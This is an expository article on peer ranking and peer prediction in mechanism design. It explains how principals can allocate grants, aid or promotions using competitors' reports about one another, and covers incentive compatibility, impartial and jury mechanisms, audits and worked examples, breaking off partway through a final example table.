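# Peer ranking and peer prediction: allocating to agents on the reports of other agents

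## Choosing among agents who know about one another

Peer ranking is a way of deciding who should receive something by asking the people who want it to judge one another. Peer prediction is a way of paying people for their judgements when nobody can check those judgements against a correct answer. Both belong to mechanism design, the part of economics and computer science that studies which rules lead self-interested people to a good result. Much of that field concerns people who report on themselves, as bidders do when they name a price in an auction. Voting theory concerns people who judge others, but it usually keeps the voters separate from the candidates. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms*, a survey by Olckers and Walsh (2022), uses "peer mechanism" to mean a rule under which the people competing for a prize also decide who gets it.

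Rules that award a prize based on competitors' reports about one another are attractive because competitors often know more about each other than any outsider does. The rules are hard to design because every competitor wants the prize and may misreport to win it.

### Three cases

The first case is a research grant. The people best able to judge a proposal in a narrow field are the other specialists, and many of them are applying for the same money. Some funders now have applicants review each other's proposals, a method called "distributed peer review". The Volkswagen Foundation reports in *Distributed Peer Review (DPR)* that applicants to one humanities programme have done this since 2024. UKRI (2026), the British public research funder, is running its own trial, and lists among the method's advantages a larger pool of reviewers, more reviews of each application and no external panel to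 recruit.

A funder could instead look for reviewers with no stake in the outcome, but might lose expertise by doing so. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied peer review at the US National Institutes of Health and found that evaluators were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. The benefit of their expertise was at least as large as the harm from their bias. That bias came from personal preferences about the work. A reviewer who has an application in the same round has a further motive to be biased.

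The same difficulty arises when a government wants to help the poorest households in a village but cannot observe who they are. Conning and Kevane (2002), in *Community-Based Targeting Mechanisms for Social Safety Nets*, argue that local people often know more about a household's needs and recent misfortunes than outside officials, who must rely on crude and outdated indicators. Their evidence is mixed. In Honduras, researchers asked randomly chosen groups of villagers to rank the same community by wealth and vulnerability, and the groups' rankings matched only weakly. In Bangladesh, group ratings agreed well with indicators from a much more expensive household survey. Trachtman, Permana and Sahadewo (2026), in *How much do our neighbors really know?*, ran an experiment in Central Java in which participants ranked other villagers' welfare. They found little evidence that neighbours' knowledge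 reflects temporary setbacks better, although this is where one would expect neighbours to have an advantage over official data. How much villagers know is therefore uncertain, and a household that describes its neighbour as needy may reduce its own chance of receiving aid.

The last case is promotion at work. *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment* (Huang, Shum et al., 2019) describes a Chinese professional service firm in which every employee rated everyone else in the department from 0 to 10. To qualify for promotion, an employee had to rank in the top half of the department's staff at the same level. Giving a high rating to a colleague at that level could therefore push the rater out of the top half, and employees did give lower ratings to colleagues at their own level who had already met the firm's other requirements for promotion.

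### The temptation to misreport

Olckers and Walsh give a simple example of the problem in which three people, a, b and c, compete for one prize. Each may nominate one or both of the others. The person with the most nominations wins, and a random draw settles a tie.

Suppose that a nominates b and c, and that b nominates c. Before c votes, c has two nominations and b has one. Suppose also that c thinks b deserves the prize. If c says so, b draws level at two and each of them wins with probability one half. If c nominates a instead, the count is one for a, one for b and two for c, and c wins outright. Handing in an empty ballot would do just as well. Honesty costs c half a chance of the prize, and the ban on voting for oneself has done nothing to prevent this. (The journal version, Olckers and Walsh (2024), in *Manipulation and peer mechanisms*, has c nominating a from the start and still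 describes a tie between b and c. The tie arises only if c votes for b.)

Agents still have an incentive to misreport when they submit rankings or grades. A competitor gains by marking down the closest rival, and can praise somebody with no prospect of winning without hurting its own chances.

### Principals, types and mechanisms

*Optimal Allocation with Peer Information* (Niemeyer and Preusser, 2025) presents a general model that covers the grant, the aid and the promotion. A *principal* (the funder, the government or the firm) has a good to allocate, and several *agents* want it. The principal would like the good to go where it is worth most. Nobody directly observes the value of allocating it to each agent, but every agent has some relevant private information. An agent's *type* is all of its private information, about itself and about the others. The part that concerns the merits of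 allocating to others is *peer information*.

In the nomination example, an agent's type is just the set of people the agent thinks deserving. A type can also be richer, such as a village household's exact knowledge of its own income together with a rough impression of its next-door neighbors' incomes.

Agents send *reports* to the principal, which may be true or false. A *mechanism* is a rule, fixed in advance, that assigns each agent a chance of winning for every possible combination of reports. The chances may add up to less than one, in which case the principal sometimes keeps the good. Some mechanisms also use *transfers*, which are payments on top of the good. Niemeyer and Preusser leave transfers out because they play a limited role in the settings they have in mind. A research grant, for example, is already money, so paying an applicant extra would amount to giving a different grant.

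It also matters whether the principal can find out who was right. *Ground truth* is a correct answer against which somebody can check a report. An instructor can get it by spending an hour regrading a student's essay. Olckers and Walsh distinguish this from cases where the agents would all agree on the answer but the principal cannot measure it, as may happen with need in a village. In other cases there is no common answer. For example, users of a social network disagree about who is interesting to follow, without any of them necessarily being mistaken.

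### What it means for honesty to be optimal

A mechanism is *dominant-strategy incentive compatible* (DIC) if truthful reporting is optimal for each agent whatever the others know or report. The nomination rule is not DIC, since c does better by hiding its true opinion of b.

If agents care only about winning, DIC implies that an agent's report cannot affect its own chance of winning. Let q(t, s) be an agent's chance of winning when it reports type t and the other agents report s. If the agent's true type is t, honesty is optimal only if q(t, s) ≥ q(t′, s) for every other type t′ it could report. The same argument with t′ as the true type gives q(t′, s) ≥ q(t, s), so the two chances are equal.

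Researchers call a mechanism *impartial* if it has this last property, that no agent's report affects that agent's own chance of winning. The argument works because agents of every type want the good, so if one report gave a better chance than another, every type would send it. It doesn't apply to auctions, because the winner pays a price. A bidder who places a low value on the item would rather lose than pay what a keen bidder pays, so different types want different outcomes, and a bid can safely affect the bidder's own chances. Without transfers, the principal can't use prices to separate types and must judge each agent by what the others say about it (its *peer value*).

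The equivalence between DIC and impartiality depends on the assumption about what agents want. Suppose a villager's report cannot affect her own household's chance of aid but can affect her brother's. The mechanism is still impartial, but it is no longer DIC because she has a reason to exaggerate her brother's poverty. Olckers and Walsh note that this kind of favouritism is common in practice and that most models leave it out.

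Even when agents care only about winning, honesty is only weakly optimal under an impartial mechanism. Because an agent's report cannot change its own chances, it does equally well by telling the truth, lying, or filling in the form at random. Impartiality removes a motive for lying but gives agents no reason to report carefully or make an effort. Olckers and Walsh warn that this indifference leaves room for stable patterns of reporting with bad outcomes.

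A weaker requirement is that a mechanism be *Bayesian incentive compatible* (BIC), meaning that truthful reporting is optimal on average, given an agent's beliefs and truthful reports by the others. Every DIC mechanism is BIC, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose that a and c each give an opinion of b, that b reports nothing, and that a cannot win. The good goes to c with probability 60 per cent if the two opinions match and 40 per cent if they differ, and otherwise it goes to b. If c believes that a probably shares c's opinion, whatever that opinion is, then c does best on average by reporting it honestly, and the rule is BIC. It is not DIC, because c would do better to switch after learning that a was about to give the opposite opinion.

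The example would be a foolish way to treat b, but it shows that BIC requires the principal to be right about what agents believe, and agents to expect honesty from one another. DIC requires neither, which is why Niemeyer and Preusser adopt it. However, DIC rules out every mechanism in which an agent's report affects its own chances of being chosen.

### Impartiality, rewards and audits

Olckers and Walsh sort the remedies for manipulation into three groups. A principal can make the mechanism impartial, pay for good reports, or audit the reports and punish false ones. A principal can also combine these remedies.

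Most of the theoretical work takes the first approach. Its most familiar form is the *jury mechanism*, in which the principal divides the agents in advance into jurors, who report but cannot win, and candidates, who can win but do not report. In the nomination example, c might serve as the only juror and choose between a and b. Then c has no reason to hide a good opinion of b, but c cannot win, even if c is the best choice.

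Paying agents for good reports requires a way to tell good reports from bad ones. When the truth can't be checked, the obvious substitute is agreement with the other reports. Olckers and Walsh describe a proposal for grant applications that moves applicants up the ranking if their reviews agree with the consensus. But a reviewer who expects the consensus to be biased then gains by slanting their own review the same way. A better scheme has to give agents a reason to report their honest opinions even when they expect to be in the minority.

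Audits require ground truth, at least in principle, and they cost more than asking. An agency that could afford to inspect every household would not need the neighbours' reports. Rai's *Targeting the Poor Using Community Information* showed how those reports could reduce the cost of inspections. In the simplest version, two households are each either rich or poor, and each knows whether the other is poor. Each tells the agency whether it is poor and whether the other is. The agency sends an inspector only if the statements conflict, and punishes whoever lied. A rich household that claims to be poor must then expect its neighbour to contradict it and trigger an inspection. If the threat is credible, both households tell the truth, their statements agree, and the agency pays for no inspections.

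Two rich households might still agree to vouch for each other's poverty. Rai proposes a fixed budget for each community, which makes the scheme immune to collusion. This makes sense if the agency always pays out the whole budget, because neighbours then cannot increase the total by lying together, whereas under an open-ended budget each false claim could bring in more money. Rai concludes that community information does not help if the government cannot commit to a fixed budget or if audits cannot verify what people say.

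The scheme also breaks down easily if the households don't know each other's position exactly. With perfect knowledge, a conflict between two statements proves that somebody lied. But if everybody is honest and each household knows its own position but independently misjudges its neighbour's one time in ten, the chance that both get the neighbour right is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. The other 19 per cent of honest pairs would set off an inspection. The inspector can establish who is poor but cannot tell a mistaken neighbour from a malicious one. If the agency punishes error anyway, a cautious household will endorse whatever its neighbour is likely to claim, and the agency will learn nothing from its report.

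There are ways to make audits more tolerant of error. Olckers and Walsh describe checking whether an agent's reports improve that agent's own position more than chance would explain. Another method, suited to large university courses, is for the instructor to grade a few assignments and mix them in among those that every student has to mark. The students do not know which ones the instructor graded, so they have reason to mark all of them properly.

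### Two meanings of "peer"

The word "peer" means different things in peer ranking and peer prediction. In peer ranking, the agents judge one another, as when grant applicants assess each other and one of them gets the grant. In peer prediction, the agents usually judge something external, such as a product's quality, and have no stake in it. They are peers because the principal has no ground truth and so scores each agent's report against the others' reports.

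Peer prediction need not involve rivalry, and peer ranking need not pay agents for their reports, but a scheme can combine the two. Olckers and Walsh cite a study of loans in which entrepreneurs assessed one another and also predicted what the others would report. The researchers adapted a peer prediction rule to pay for both answers, so that an entrepreneur who expected the others to be honest would earn the most, on average, by being honest too. The payment had to outweigh the incentive to misreport that the loan itself created.

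## Peer value: what the others' reports say about an agent

Under an impartial rule, the principal has to judge each agent by what the others report. Niemeyer and Preusser (forthcoming in *Theoretical Economics*) use the term *peer value* for how much the principal can expect to gain by choosing a particular agent, judging only by what the other agents report. In their model, knowing anything beyond this about an agent's merits would not help a principal who uses a DIC mechanism.

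### From types to peer values

Let u_i be the principal's payoff from giving the good to agent i. It lies between −1 and 1. Keeping the good is worth 0, so the principal would rather keep it than give it to agent i when u_i is negative. Nobody observes u_i. Each agent i has a type θ_i, drawn from a finite list, and θ_-i stands for the types of every agent except i.

The principal also has a belief about types and values, given by a joint probability distribution. Niemeyer and Preusser allow any such distribution, so an agent need not know its own value.

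Agents get a payoff of 1 from winning and 0 from losing. The results do not change if some types want the good more than others, as long as every type wants it. The results also hold for an unpleasant task that every type wants to avoid.

In this notation, agent i's peer value is E[u_i | θ_-i], the average of u_i across all the cases in which the other agents have the types they report. To see why it matters, take any DIC mechanism. Agent i's chance of winning cannot depend on its own report, so it is some function q_i(θ_-i) of the others' reports alone. Now hold those reports fixed and let agent i's type vary. Allocating to agent i contributes, on average,

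Σ Pr(θ_i | θ_-i) × q_i(θ_-i) × E[u_i | θ_i, θ_-i],

where the sum runs over agent i's possible types. The middle factor is the same in every term, so it comes out of the sum. What remains is an average, over agent i's types, of the value expected at each type, and that is simply E[u_i | θ_-i]. Adding up over agents and over all possible reports gives

principal's payoff = Σ_i E[ q_i(θ_-i) × E[u_i | θ_-i] ].

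The distribution of types and the peer values determine which DIC mechanisms are optimal. Given these, agent i's own information about u_i makes no difference, so the same mechanisms are optimal whether the agents know their own merits perfectly or not at all.

The formula also implies that no DIC mechanism can do better than always giving the good to the agent with the highest peer value, or keeping it when all peer values are negative. That rule is usually not DIC, because an agent can lower its rivals' peer values through its reports until its own is the highest. Ranking-based mechanisms are designed to come close to the rule's performance without creating this incentive.

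### An example with two peers

Suppose a candidate is worth +1 or −1 with equal chance. Two peers, who are not candidates themselves, each see a signal of the candidate's worth that is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. If both report "good", the odds that the candidate is worth +1 are 0.8 × 0.8 to 0.2 × 0.2, or 16 to 1. The peer value is then 16/17 − 1/17, about 0.88. If the reports split, they cancel out and the peer value is 0.

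The candidate also has a signal, which is right 90 per cent of the time. A good signal multiplies the odds by nine and a bad one divides them by nine.

| Peers' reports | How often | Peer value | Value if the candidate's own signal is good | Value if it is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | 34% | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| Split | 32% | 0 | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| Both bad | 34% | −0.88 | −0.28 | −0.99 |

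The candidate is the best-informed person in the example, but under DIC the principal cannot use the candidate's signal to decide whether the candidate wins. This causes a loss only when the peers disagree, because the signal would then determine the decision. When the peers agree, the signal moves the estimate without changing its sign, so a principal choosing between giving the good to this candidate and keeping it would make the same decision with or without the signal.

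A principal who relies on peer values earns 0.34 × 0.88, or about 0.30, on average. A principal who could also read the candidate's signal would earn another 0.32 × 0.5 × 0.80, for a total of about 0.43. If there were a second candidate worth, for example, 0.5, the difference between 0.99 and 0.28 would matter too.

### Nominations, shared circumstances and networks

In the nomination problem, if the principal wants to give the good to the agent with the most support, u_i can be the share of the other agents who nominate i. This share doesn't depend on i's own ballot, so peer value equals u_i. The principal therefore loses no information by requiring DIC, and the only difficulty is the incentives.

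Agents' reports about themselves can provide peer information, even if the agents have no opinions about one another. Suppose two farmers in the same valley each know only whether their own farm is worth helping (+1) or not (−1). Each case is equally likely, but the farms share the same weather, so their values match three times out of four. If one farmer reports that their own farm is worth helping, the other's peer value is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and if they report that it is not, the other's peer value is −0.5. Economists call this a case of correlated private values.

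Households may instead be connected by a social network, with each informed only about its neighbours. If households' circumstances are otherwise unrelated, a household's peer value depends only on its neighbours' reports. A household without neighbours has a fixed peer value, however deserving it is. Each household can affect the peer values of only its few neighbours, which limits the damage a lie can do.

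### When the reports are worthless

If no agent's peer value E[u_i | θ_-i] depends on what the others report, the principal gains nothing by asking for reports. The best DIC mechanism then gives the good to the agent who had the highest expected value before any reports, or to nobody. This happens in the standard case where each agent knows only its own value and the values are statistically independent.

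Niemeyer and Preusser show that reports can be useless even when peer values vary, if the agents are symmetric and the principal must give the good away. In an example with three such agents, each knows only whether its own value is high or low. Because the agents are interchangeable, the principal can shuffle their names before applying any rule without changing its average payoff. After the shuffle, an agent's chance of getting the good is g(k), which depends only on the number k of other agents who report "high".

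If all three agents report "low", each has chance g(0), and the chances must add up to one, so g(0) = 1/3. If exactly one reports "high", that agent has chance g(0) and the other two have g(1), so g(1) = 1/3. With two "high" reports, the chances add up to one only if g(2) = 1/3. Every DIC mechanism therefore does exactly as well as drawing lots.

The argument fails if the principal may keep the good, because the agents' chances of getting it no longer have to add up to one. In the valley, for example, the principal could ask one farmer about the other, and help the other only if the answer is favourable. The argument also fails if agents can single one another out, as they do when they nominate.

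### Side bets

Peer value uses correlation between agents' types to guide the allocation, whereas an older literature uses it to make agents reveal what they know about themselves. In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, Crémer and McLean (1988) studied auctions in which bidders have information about each other that the seller lacks, and characterised when the seller can earn as much as if it knew what every bidder was willing to pay. Ordinarily a seller must leave keen bidders some of the gain, since they could pretend to be less keen. Crémer and McLean's seller removes the incentive to pretend by using lotteries that amount to side bets on the other bidders' types.

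Suppose a bidder with a high value thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the rival's value is also high, while a bidder with a low value puts the chance at 30 per cent. The seller attaches a bet to every low bid. The bidder receives 3 if the rival also bids low and pays 7 if the rival bids high. The bet is fair for a bidder whose value is low, since 0.7 × 3 = 0.3 × 7. A high-value bidder who bids low expects to lose 4, since 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 7 = −4. If bidding low would otherwise save less than 4, the high-value bidder bids honestly and the seller can charge the full value.

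*Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019) notes that even an arbitrarily small correlation is typically enough for full extraction. But the stakes grow as the correlation shrinks. With beliefs of 51 and 49 per cent instead of 70 and 30, the seller needs a bet that pays 98 or costs 102 to impose the same expected loss of 4. Bidders who dislike risk or cannot cover such losses would not accept it. *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* (Amarante, 2003) cites a proof by Robert that full extraction fails under either condition.

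The bets also depend on what bidders believe. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, point out that a bidder's beliefs about rivals need not reveal the bidder's own valuation. If a keen bidder and a reluctant one hold the same beliefs, they see every bet the same way, so no bet can separate them. However, *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) finds that full extraction can survive small enough uncertainty about beliefs, and *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) shows that a modest number of samples can replace the seller's exact knowledge of the distribution.

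A funder choosing among grant applicants has no payments with which to reward their reports. It could instead make an applicant's chance of winning depend on whether that applicant's report fits the others', which BIC allows but DIC does not.

### Using an agent's own report without money

The weaker requirement does not always help. In the example with two peers, the principal wants to give the good to a candidate who claims a good signal when the peers split. A candidate with a bad signal would then claim a good one, unless admitting the bad signal also brought some extra chance of winning. The principal loses least by granting that chance when the peers split, but even then loses 0.80 each time, which cancels the gain. No BIC rule gives the principal more than the 0.30 already achieved by using peer values.

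*Mechanisms without transfers for fully biased agents* (Kattwinkel, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2023) studies a principal who must choose between two options when one agent always wants the first and the other always wants the second, as when a good must go to one of two rivals. In this setting, every DIC mechanism ignores both reports.

BIC can allow much more. Let each agent's type be +1 or −1, and suppose the first option is worth +1 to the principal when the types match and −1 when they differ, while the second is worth 0. If the types are independent and equally likely, the principal can pick the first option whenever the reports match. Each agent thinks the other is equally likely to report either type, so its own report doesn't affect its chances of getting either option, and the principal earns 1/2 on average instead of 0.

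This fails if the agents' types are even slightly correlated. If opposite types are a little more likely than matching ones, the agent who wants a match will report the opposite of its true type. Kattwinkel and colleagues prove that only constant mechanisms are then BIC. More generally, they show that under any BIC mechanism in this setting, every type of each agent must be indifferent among all its possible reports. This is because the agents' interests are exactly opposed, so one could gain from its private information only by making the other worse off, and the other could prevent this by ignoring its own information and reporting at random. The more the agents' types reveal about each other, the harder it is to keep everyone indifferent. With transfers, the same kind of correlation would have let the principal implement any rule.

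They apply the result to a manager who divides a budget between two departments. Consulting the department heads can raise expected returns only if at least one head knows something relevant to the other department's returns.

#### Asking candidates about themselves

Correlated information is more useful when it comes from somebody with no stake in the outcome. *Selecting a Winner with External Referees* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2023) studies a principal who receives a report on each candidate from an outside referee and can also ask the candidates whether they are suitable. Each candidate is suitable with probability one half, independently of the others, and knows whether they are suitable at least as accurately as the referee does. The best DIC rule uses only the referees' reports and breaks ties at random.

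Their best BIC rule also starts with the referees' reports, but uses the candidates' own claims to break ties. In one example, two candidates know their own suitability perfectly and the referees are right 75 per cent of the time. If only one candidate claims to be suitable, that candidate wins for certain when both referee reports are favourable, but with probability one third when both are unfavourable.

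An unsuitable candidate who claims to be suitable therefore adds 1/2 to its probability of winning when both reports are favourable (probability 1/8) and subtracts 1/6 when both are unfavourable (probability 3/8). The expected gain and loss are equal, so honesty is optimal. The principal must sometimes favour a candidate who admits to being unsuitable so that it can trust candidates' claims in other cases.

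The gain in this example is small, with the winner suitable 65.6 per cent of the time, compared with 62.5 per cent under the best DIC rule. When candidates know their own suitability perfectly, the largest possible advantage is about 3 percentage points with two candidates and 6.5 with three, according to the formulas of Bloch and colleagues. The advantage shrinks as more candidates are added and is negligible with ten or more. The rule punishes false claims only when every referee report is unfavourable, which happens about one time in a thousand with ten candidates.

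They then had each candidate report on the next one around a circle. With two candidates, BIC now offers no improvement over DIC. With more, it offers some, but always less than under self-evaluation with equally precise signals. Under self-evaluation, the principal has to deter unsuitable candidates from claiming to be suitable. It can punish a false claim in the rare case where all the referee reports are bad, which leaves it free to use honest claims in the common case. Under peer evaluation, the principal has to make a candidate who sees a strong rival willing to say so. Because a strong rival tends to get a good referee report, the principal has to act on a peer's praise in the rare case and against it in the common one.

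This is a weaker argument against asking peers than it seems. Bloch and colleagues compare *anonymous* rules, under which a candidate's chances depend on the scores everyone received but not on who gave them. Such a rule cannot rely more on a report when its author has no chance of winning. Suppose there are three candidates, each knows the next one's suitability almost perfectly, and the referees do little better than guess. Anonymous self-evaluation then selects a suitable winner slightly more than half the time. The principal could instead pick one candidate at random as the sole juror, and give the prize to the next candidate if the juror approves and to the remaining one if not. The winner is then suitable almost 75 per cent of the time, and the rule is DIC.

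#### Goods that agents may not want

Niemeyer and Preusser's agents always want to win, but a patient offered a donor organ may not want it, since it could be a poor one. In *Allocating Common-Value Goods*, Sato and Shirakawa (2026) model a designer who wants to hand out as many identical goods as possible to agents who want them only if the quality is high. Quality is the same for everyone, and each agent has partial information about it. Here the others' reports let the designer screen an agent's own claim, and they also determine what the agent learns about quality from being offered the good.

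In the optimal rule, the designer sorts agents into groups by how optimistic they are and offers each group the good, with some fixed probability, when the others' information is favourable enough. Suppose there are two agents, and each one's belief that quality is high is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent with a belief below 3/8 never gets the good. An agent between 3/8 and 3/4 gets it whenever the other's belief is at least 1/4. An agent above 3/4 gets it when the two beliefs add up to at least 1, which is exactly when the pooled evidence favours high quality. An agent at 3/8 who receives an offer learns that the other's belief is at least 1/4. This raises its own belief to 1/2, so it is just willing to accept.

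Pessimists would also accept the good if the others were confident enough. But if the designer offered it to them only on very strong evidence, optimists would pose as pessimists to get the good only when it was almost certainly fine. The designer therefore leaves the pessimists out.

Sato and Shirakawa also consider *ex post* incentive compatibility, which requires honesty to be optimal even for an agent who knows everyone else's information. The designer then does best by allocating only when the pooled evidence favours high quality. In the example with two agents, this reduces each agent's chance of getting the good from about 52.6 per cent to 50 per cent.

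### What robustness to beliefs is worth

A BIC rule works only if the principal is right about the agents' beliefs. In the example with referees, the one-third chance is correct for candidates who think that referees are right 75 per cent of the time. If they think the figure is 60 per cent, an unsuitable candidate expects to gain 0.10 from a false claim in the favourable case and lose only 0.05 in the unfavourable one. Every candidate then claims to be suitable, and the principal is left with the referees' reports and a coin toss, just as under the best DIC rule. The failure does little harm in this example because the referees' reports come first, but the matching rule for two rivals has no such fallback.

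Under a DIC mechanism, the principal needs beliefs only to turn reports into peer values. If it overrates the accuracy of the peers' signals, it may pick the wrong agent, but agents still have no reason to lie. In exchange, the principal gives up any gain from using an agent's own report to decide that agent's chances. That gain was about three percentage points in the examples with referees and common-value goods. It was far larger in the contest between two rivals with independent types, but that larger gain disappears with the slightest correlation between types, and agents who know things about one another will usually have correlated types.

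Robustness is this easy to achieve only because the agents do not care who else wins. *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities* (Makihara, 2026) studies agents who want the good but also benefit when it goes to someone who values it highly, as coworkers may when the best colleague is promoted. Each agent knows its own value and those of its neighbours in a network. Makihara requires the good to go to the right agent in every equilibrium, whatever the agents believe about one another, which is a stronger condition than honesty being optimal. A rule that meets this requirement exists if and only if at least two agents are connected to everyone else. These two know each other's values, so the principal can compare their reports and withhold part of the good when they conflict.

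One such agent is enough if no agent rules out any possibility about the others' values and behaviour. If the principal only needs honesty to be optimal for agents who expect the others to be honest, it is enough for every agent to have at least one neighbour.

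## The best possible mechanisms and why they are complicated

A research funder that keeps reviewers and applicants separate, as is usual, is using a jury mechanism. Once the principal has fixed who is a juror and who is a candidate, the best it can do is give the good to the candidate with the highest expected value given the jurors' reports, or keep it if no candidate's expected value is positive. Whether a different kind of mechanism would do better depends on how many agents there are and whether the principal may keep the good.

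### When a jury is enough

Take two agents, A and B, and a DIC rule that uses no lotteries. Suppose A wins when B reports b, and B wins when A reports a. An agent's own report cannot affect its own chances, so if A reported a and B reported b, both would win, which is impossible with only one good. So at most one of the two can ever win, and the other can only serve as a juror. Lotteries don't help, because any DIC lottery between two agents is a mixture of such rules. Some jury mechanism is therefore always optimal with two agents.

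This also holds for three agents if the principal must give the good away. In *Simple Allocation with Correlated Types*, an earlier version of their work on peer information, Niemeyer and Preusser (2023) prove that every DIC mechanism for three agents then amounts to picking one of them at random as juror and letting that agent's report decide which of the other two gets the good. The principal can therefore do no better than to pick the most useful juror in advance and ignore what the other two know.

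The limit is two agents when the principal may keep the good and three when the principal must give it away, because keeping the good is like giving it to an extra agent who is worth 0 and has nothing to report. Three agents with a principal who may keep the good are therefore a special case of four agents with a principal who must give it away, and in this case fixed roles can waste information.

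Suppose A, B and C sit in a circle, in clockwise order, and each privately knows a number, 0 or 1. The numbers are never all equal, and the other six combinations are equally likely. Exactly one agent with a 0 is therefore followed clockwise by an agent with a 1. The good is worth 1 if it goes to the remaining agent, and nothing otherwise. The principal can ask all three for their numbers and give the good to the right agent every time. This is DIC because no agent's own report affects whether they win. A, for example, wins exactly when B reports 0 and C reports 1.

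A jury does worse. If A is the only juror and reports 1, B is the right choice in two of the three cases. If A reports 0, C is the right choice in two of three, so the principal earns 2/3 on average. With two jurors there is only one candidate, who is the right choice a third of the time. The principal earns 1 under the better rule because each agent is a juror for some combinations of reports and the winner for others.

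This rule works only if the principal can keep the good. Three reports of 0 never occur if everybody is honest, but the mechanism must still specify an outcome for them. Giving the good to A would mean that A also wins when A reports 1 and the others report 0, when B should win. Giving it to B or C causes the same problem. So if the principal must always give the good away, the best it can do is the jury's 2/3.

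Juries waste less when there are many similar agents. Niemeyer and Preusser consider agents who are exchangeable as sources, meaning roughly that any two of them have access to the same information about a third. Suppose n more such agents are added to a DIC mechanism for n agents. The principal can make the newcomers jurors and the original agents candidates, and treat each newcomer's report as if it came from a particular original agent. The newcomers' reports about a candidate are statistically as informative as those of the other original agents. The candidate's own report is missing, but under DIC it could not affect that candidate's chances anyway. A jury mechanism with 2n agents therefore does at least as well as the best DIC mechanism with n, and if the agents' values are bounded, the loss from using a jury disappears as the group grows.

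One extra juror can be enough if everyone sees the same public evidence and any further information an agent has concerns only that agent. A single newcomer who has seen the evidence can then replace all the original agents as a source. This condition is less plausible in a village, where a household's next-door neighbours know things about it that nobody else does. Those neighbours are the best witnesses, but they can serve as jurors only if they stop being candidates. Even where the condition holds, the result only compares juries with other DIC mechanisms, and all of them may be far from finding the most deserving agent.

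### Promises and conflicts

Thinking of a DIC mechanism as a collection of promises helps show what the principal gives up by leaving roles open. Each promise specifies a recipient and a combination of reports by the others, such as "B wins if A reports *right* and C reports *back*", and cannot depend on the recipient's own report.

A *profile* consists of one report from each agent. If the principal gives the good to B at one profile, it must also give the good to B at every profile that differs only in B's report. At some of these profiles, B's report may show that A is a much better choice, but the principal must still give the good to B. The principal therefore loses most by promising the good to an agent who knows a lot about the others.

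Niemeyer and Preusser represent these constraints as a *feasibility graph*. Each possible promise is a vertex, and an edge joins two promises if some profile would trigger both, since the principal could not keep both. With three agents and ten possible types each, there are 10 × 10 combinations of the others' reports for each agent, so the graph has 300 vertices.

A deterministic mechanism, one that never uses a lottery, is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. A random mechanism assigns each vertex a number from 0 to 1, which is the recipient's chance of winning when the others send that vertex's reports. The recipients' chances of winning at each profile must add up to at most 1.

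Each vertex also has a weight, which is the probability that the others have the types in question multiplied by the recipient's peer value given those types. The principal's payoff is the sum of the chances, each multiplied by its weight. This sum is linear, so the average of two mechanisms yields the average of their payoffs, and the principal does at least as well with one of the two. It can therefore consider only the *extreme points*, the mechanisms that are not averages of other DIC mechanisms. Every deterministic mechanism is an extreme point. If there were no others, the principal could ignore lotteries.

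### Seven promises in a circle

The smallest example in Niemeyer and Preusser's work has three agents and a principal who may keep the good. A reports *left* or *right*, B reports *up* or *down*, and C reports *front*, *centre* or *back*, so there are twelve possible profiles of reports. The example uses seven promises, where each conflicts with the next and the last conflicts with the first.

| Promise | Winner | Reports that trigger it | Profile where it conflicts with the next promise |
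|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B down, C centre | right, down, centre |
| 2 | C | A right, B down | right, down, back |
| 3 | B | A right, C back | right, up, back |
| 4 | C | A right, B up | right, up, front |
| 5 | A | B up, C front | left, up, front |
| 6 | C | A left, B up | left, up, centre |
| 7 | B | A left, C centre | left, down, centre |

Suppose each of these promises has the same positive weight, and every other promise has a negative weight and is not worth making. For instance, suppose the twelve profiles are equally likely, and the winner's peer value is 1 for promises to A and B and 2/3 for promises to C. The reports that trigger each promise to A or B have probability 1/6, and those that trigger each promise to C have probability 1/4, so every promise in the table has weight 1/6.

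A deterministic mechanism cannot keep two neighbouring promises, so in a circle of seven it can keep at most three, such as promises 1, 3 and 5.

Now suppose the principal makes all seven promises, but each gives only a one-half chance of winning. At each of the seven profiles in the table, exactly two promises apply, so the chances add up to 1. At three of the other five profiles (*left, up, back*; *right, up, centre*; and *right, down, front*), only a promise to C applies, so C wins with probability one half and otherwise the principal keeps the good. At the last two, *left, down, front* and *left, down, back*, no promise applies, so the principal keeps the good. The mechanism is feasible at all twelve profiles, and no agent's report affects its own chances.

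Seven half-chances add up to 3.5 promises, compared with 3 for the best deterministic mechanism. With the weights above, the principal earns 7/12, or about 0.58, instead of 0.50.

No mechanism can do better than 3.5. The chances on two neighbouring promises add up to at most 1. Adding up this limit over the seven neighbouring pairs in the circle counts every promise twice, so twice the total is at most 7. To reach 3.5, each pair must add up to exactly 1. If promise 1 has chance p, promise 2 must have 1 − p, promise 3 must have p, and so on up to promise 7, which has p. Promises 7 and 1 are also neighbours, so p + p = 1, and the only optimum gives every promise a chance of one half.

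The principal has to draw the lottery after hearing the reports. If it instead tossed a coin beforehand to choose between two deterministic mechanisms, and announced the result, it would keep at most three promises under either mechanism, and therefore at most three on average.

#### A coin toss between unequal candidates

One might expect lotteries to matter only for breaking ties between similar agents. Niemeyer and Preusser use the same seven promises to show otherwise, in a setting where each agent knows only its own value. With convenient numbers, A is worth 1 if its type is *left* and 0 if it is *right*. B is worth 1 if *down* and 0 if *up*. C is worth 3/4 if *front* or *back*, and 0 if *centre*. Only five profiles ever occur, each with probability 1/5:

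| Profile | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, down, centre | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| right, down, back | 0 | 1 | 3/4 |
| right, up, back | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |
| right, up, front | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |
| left, up, front | 1 | 0 | 3/4 |

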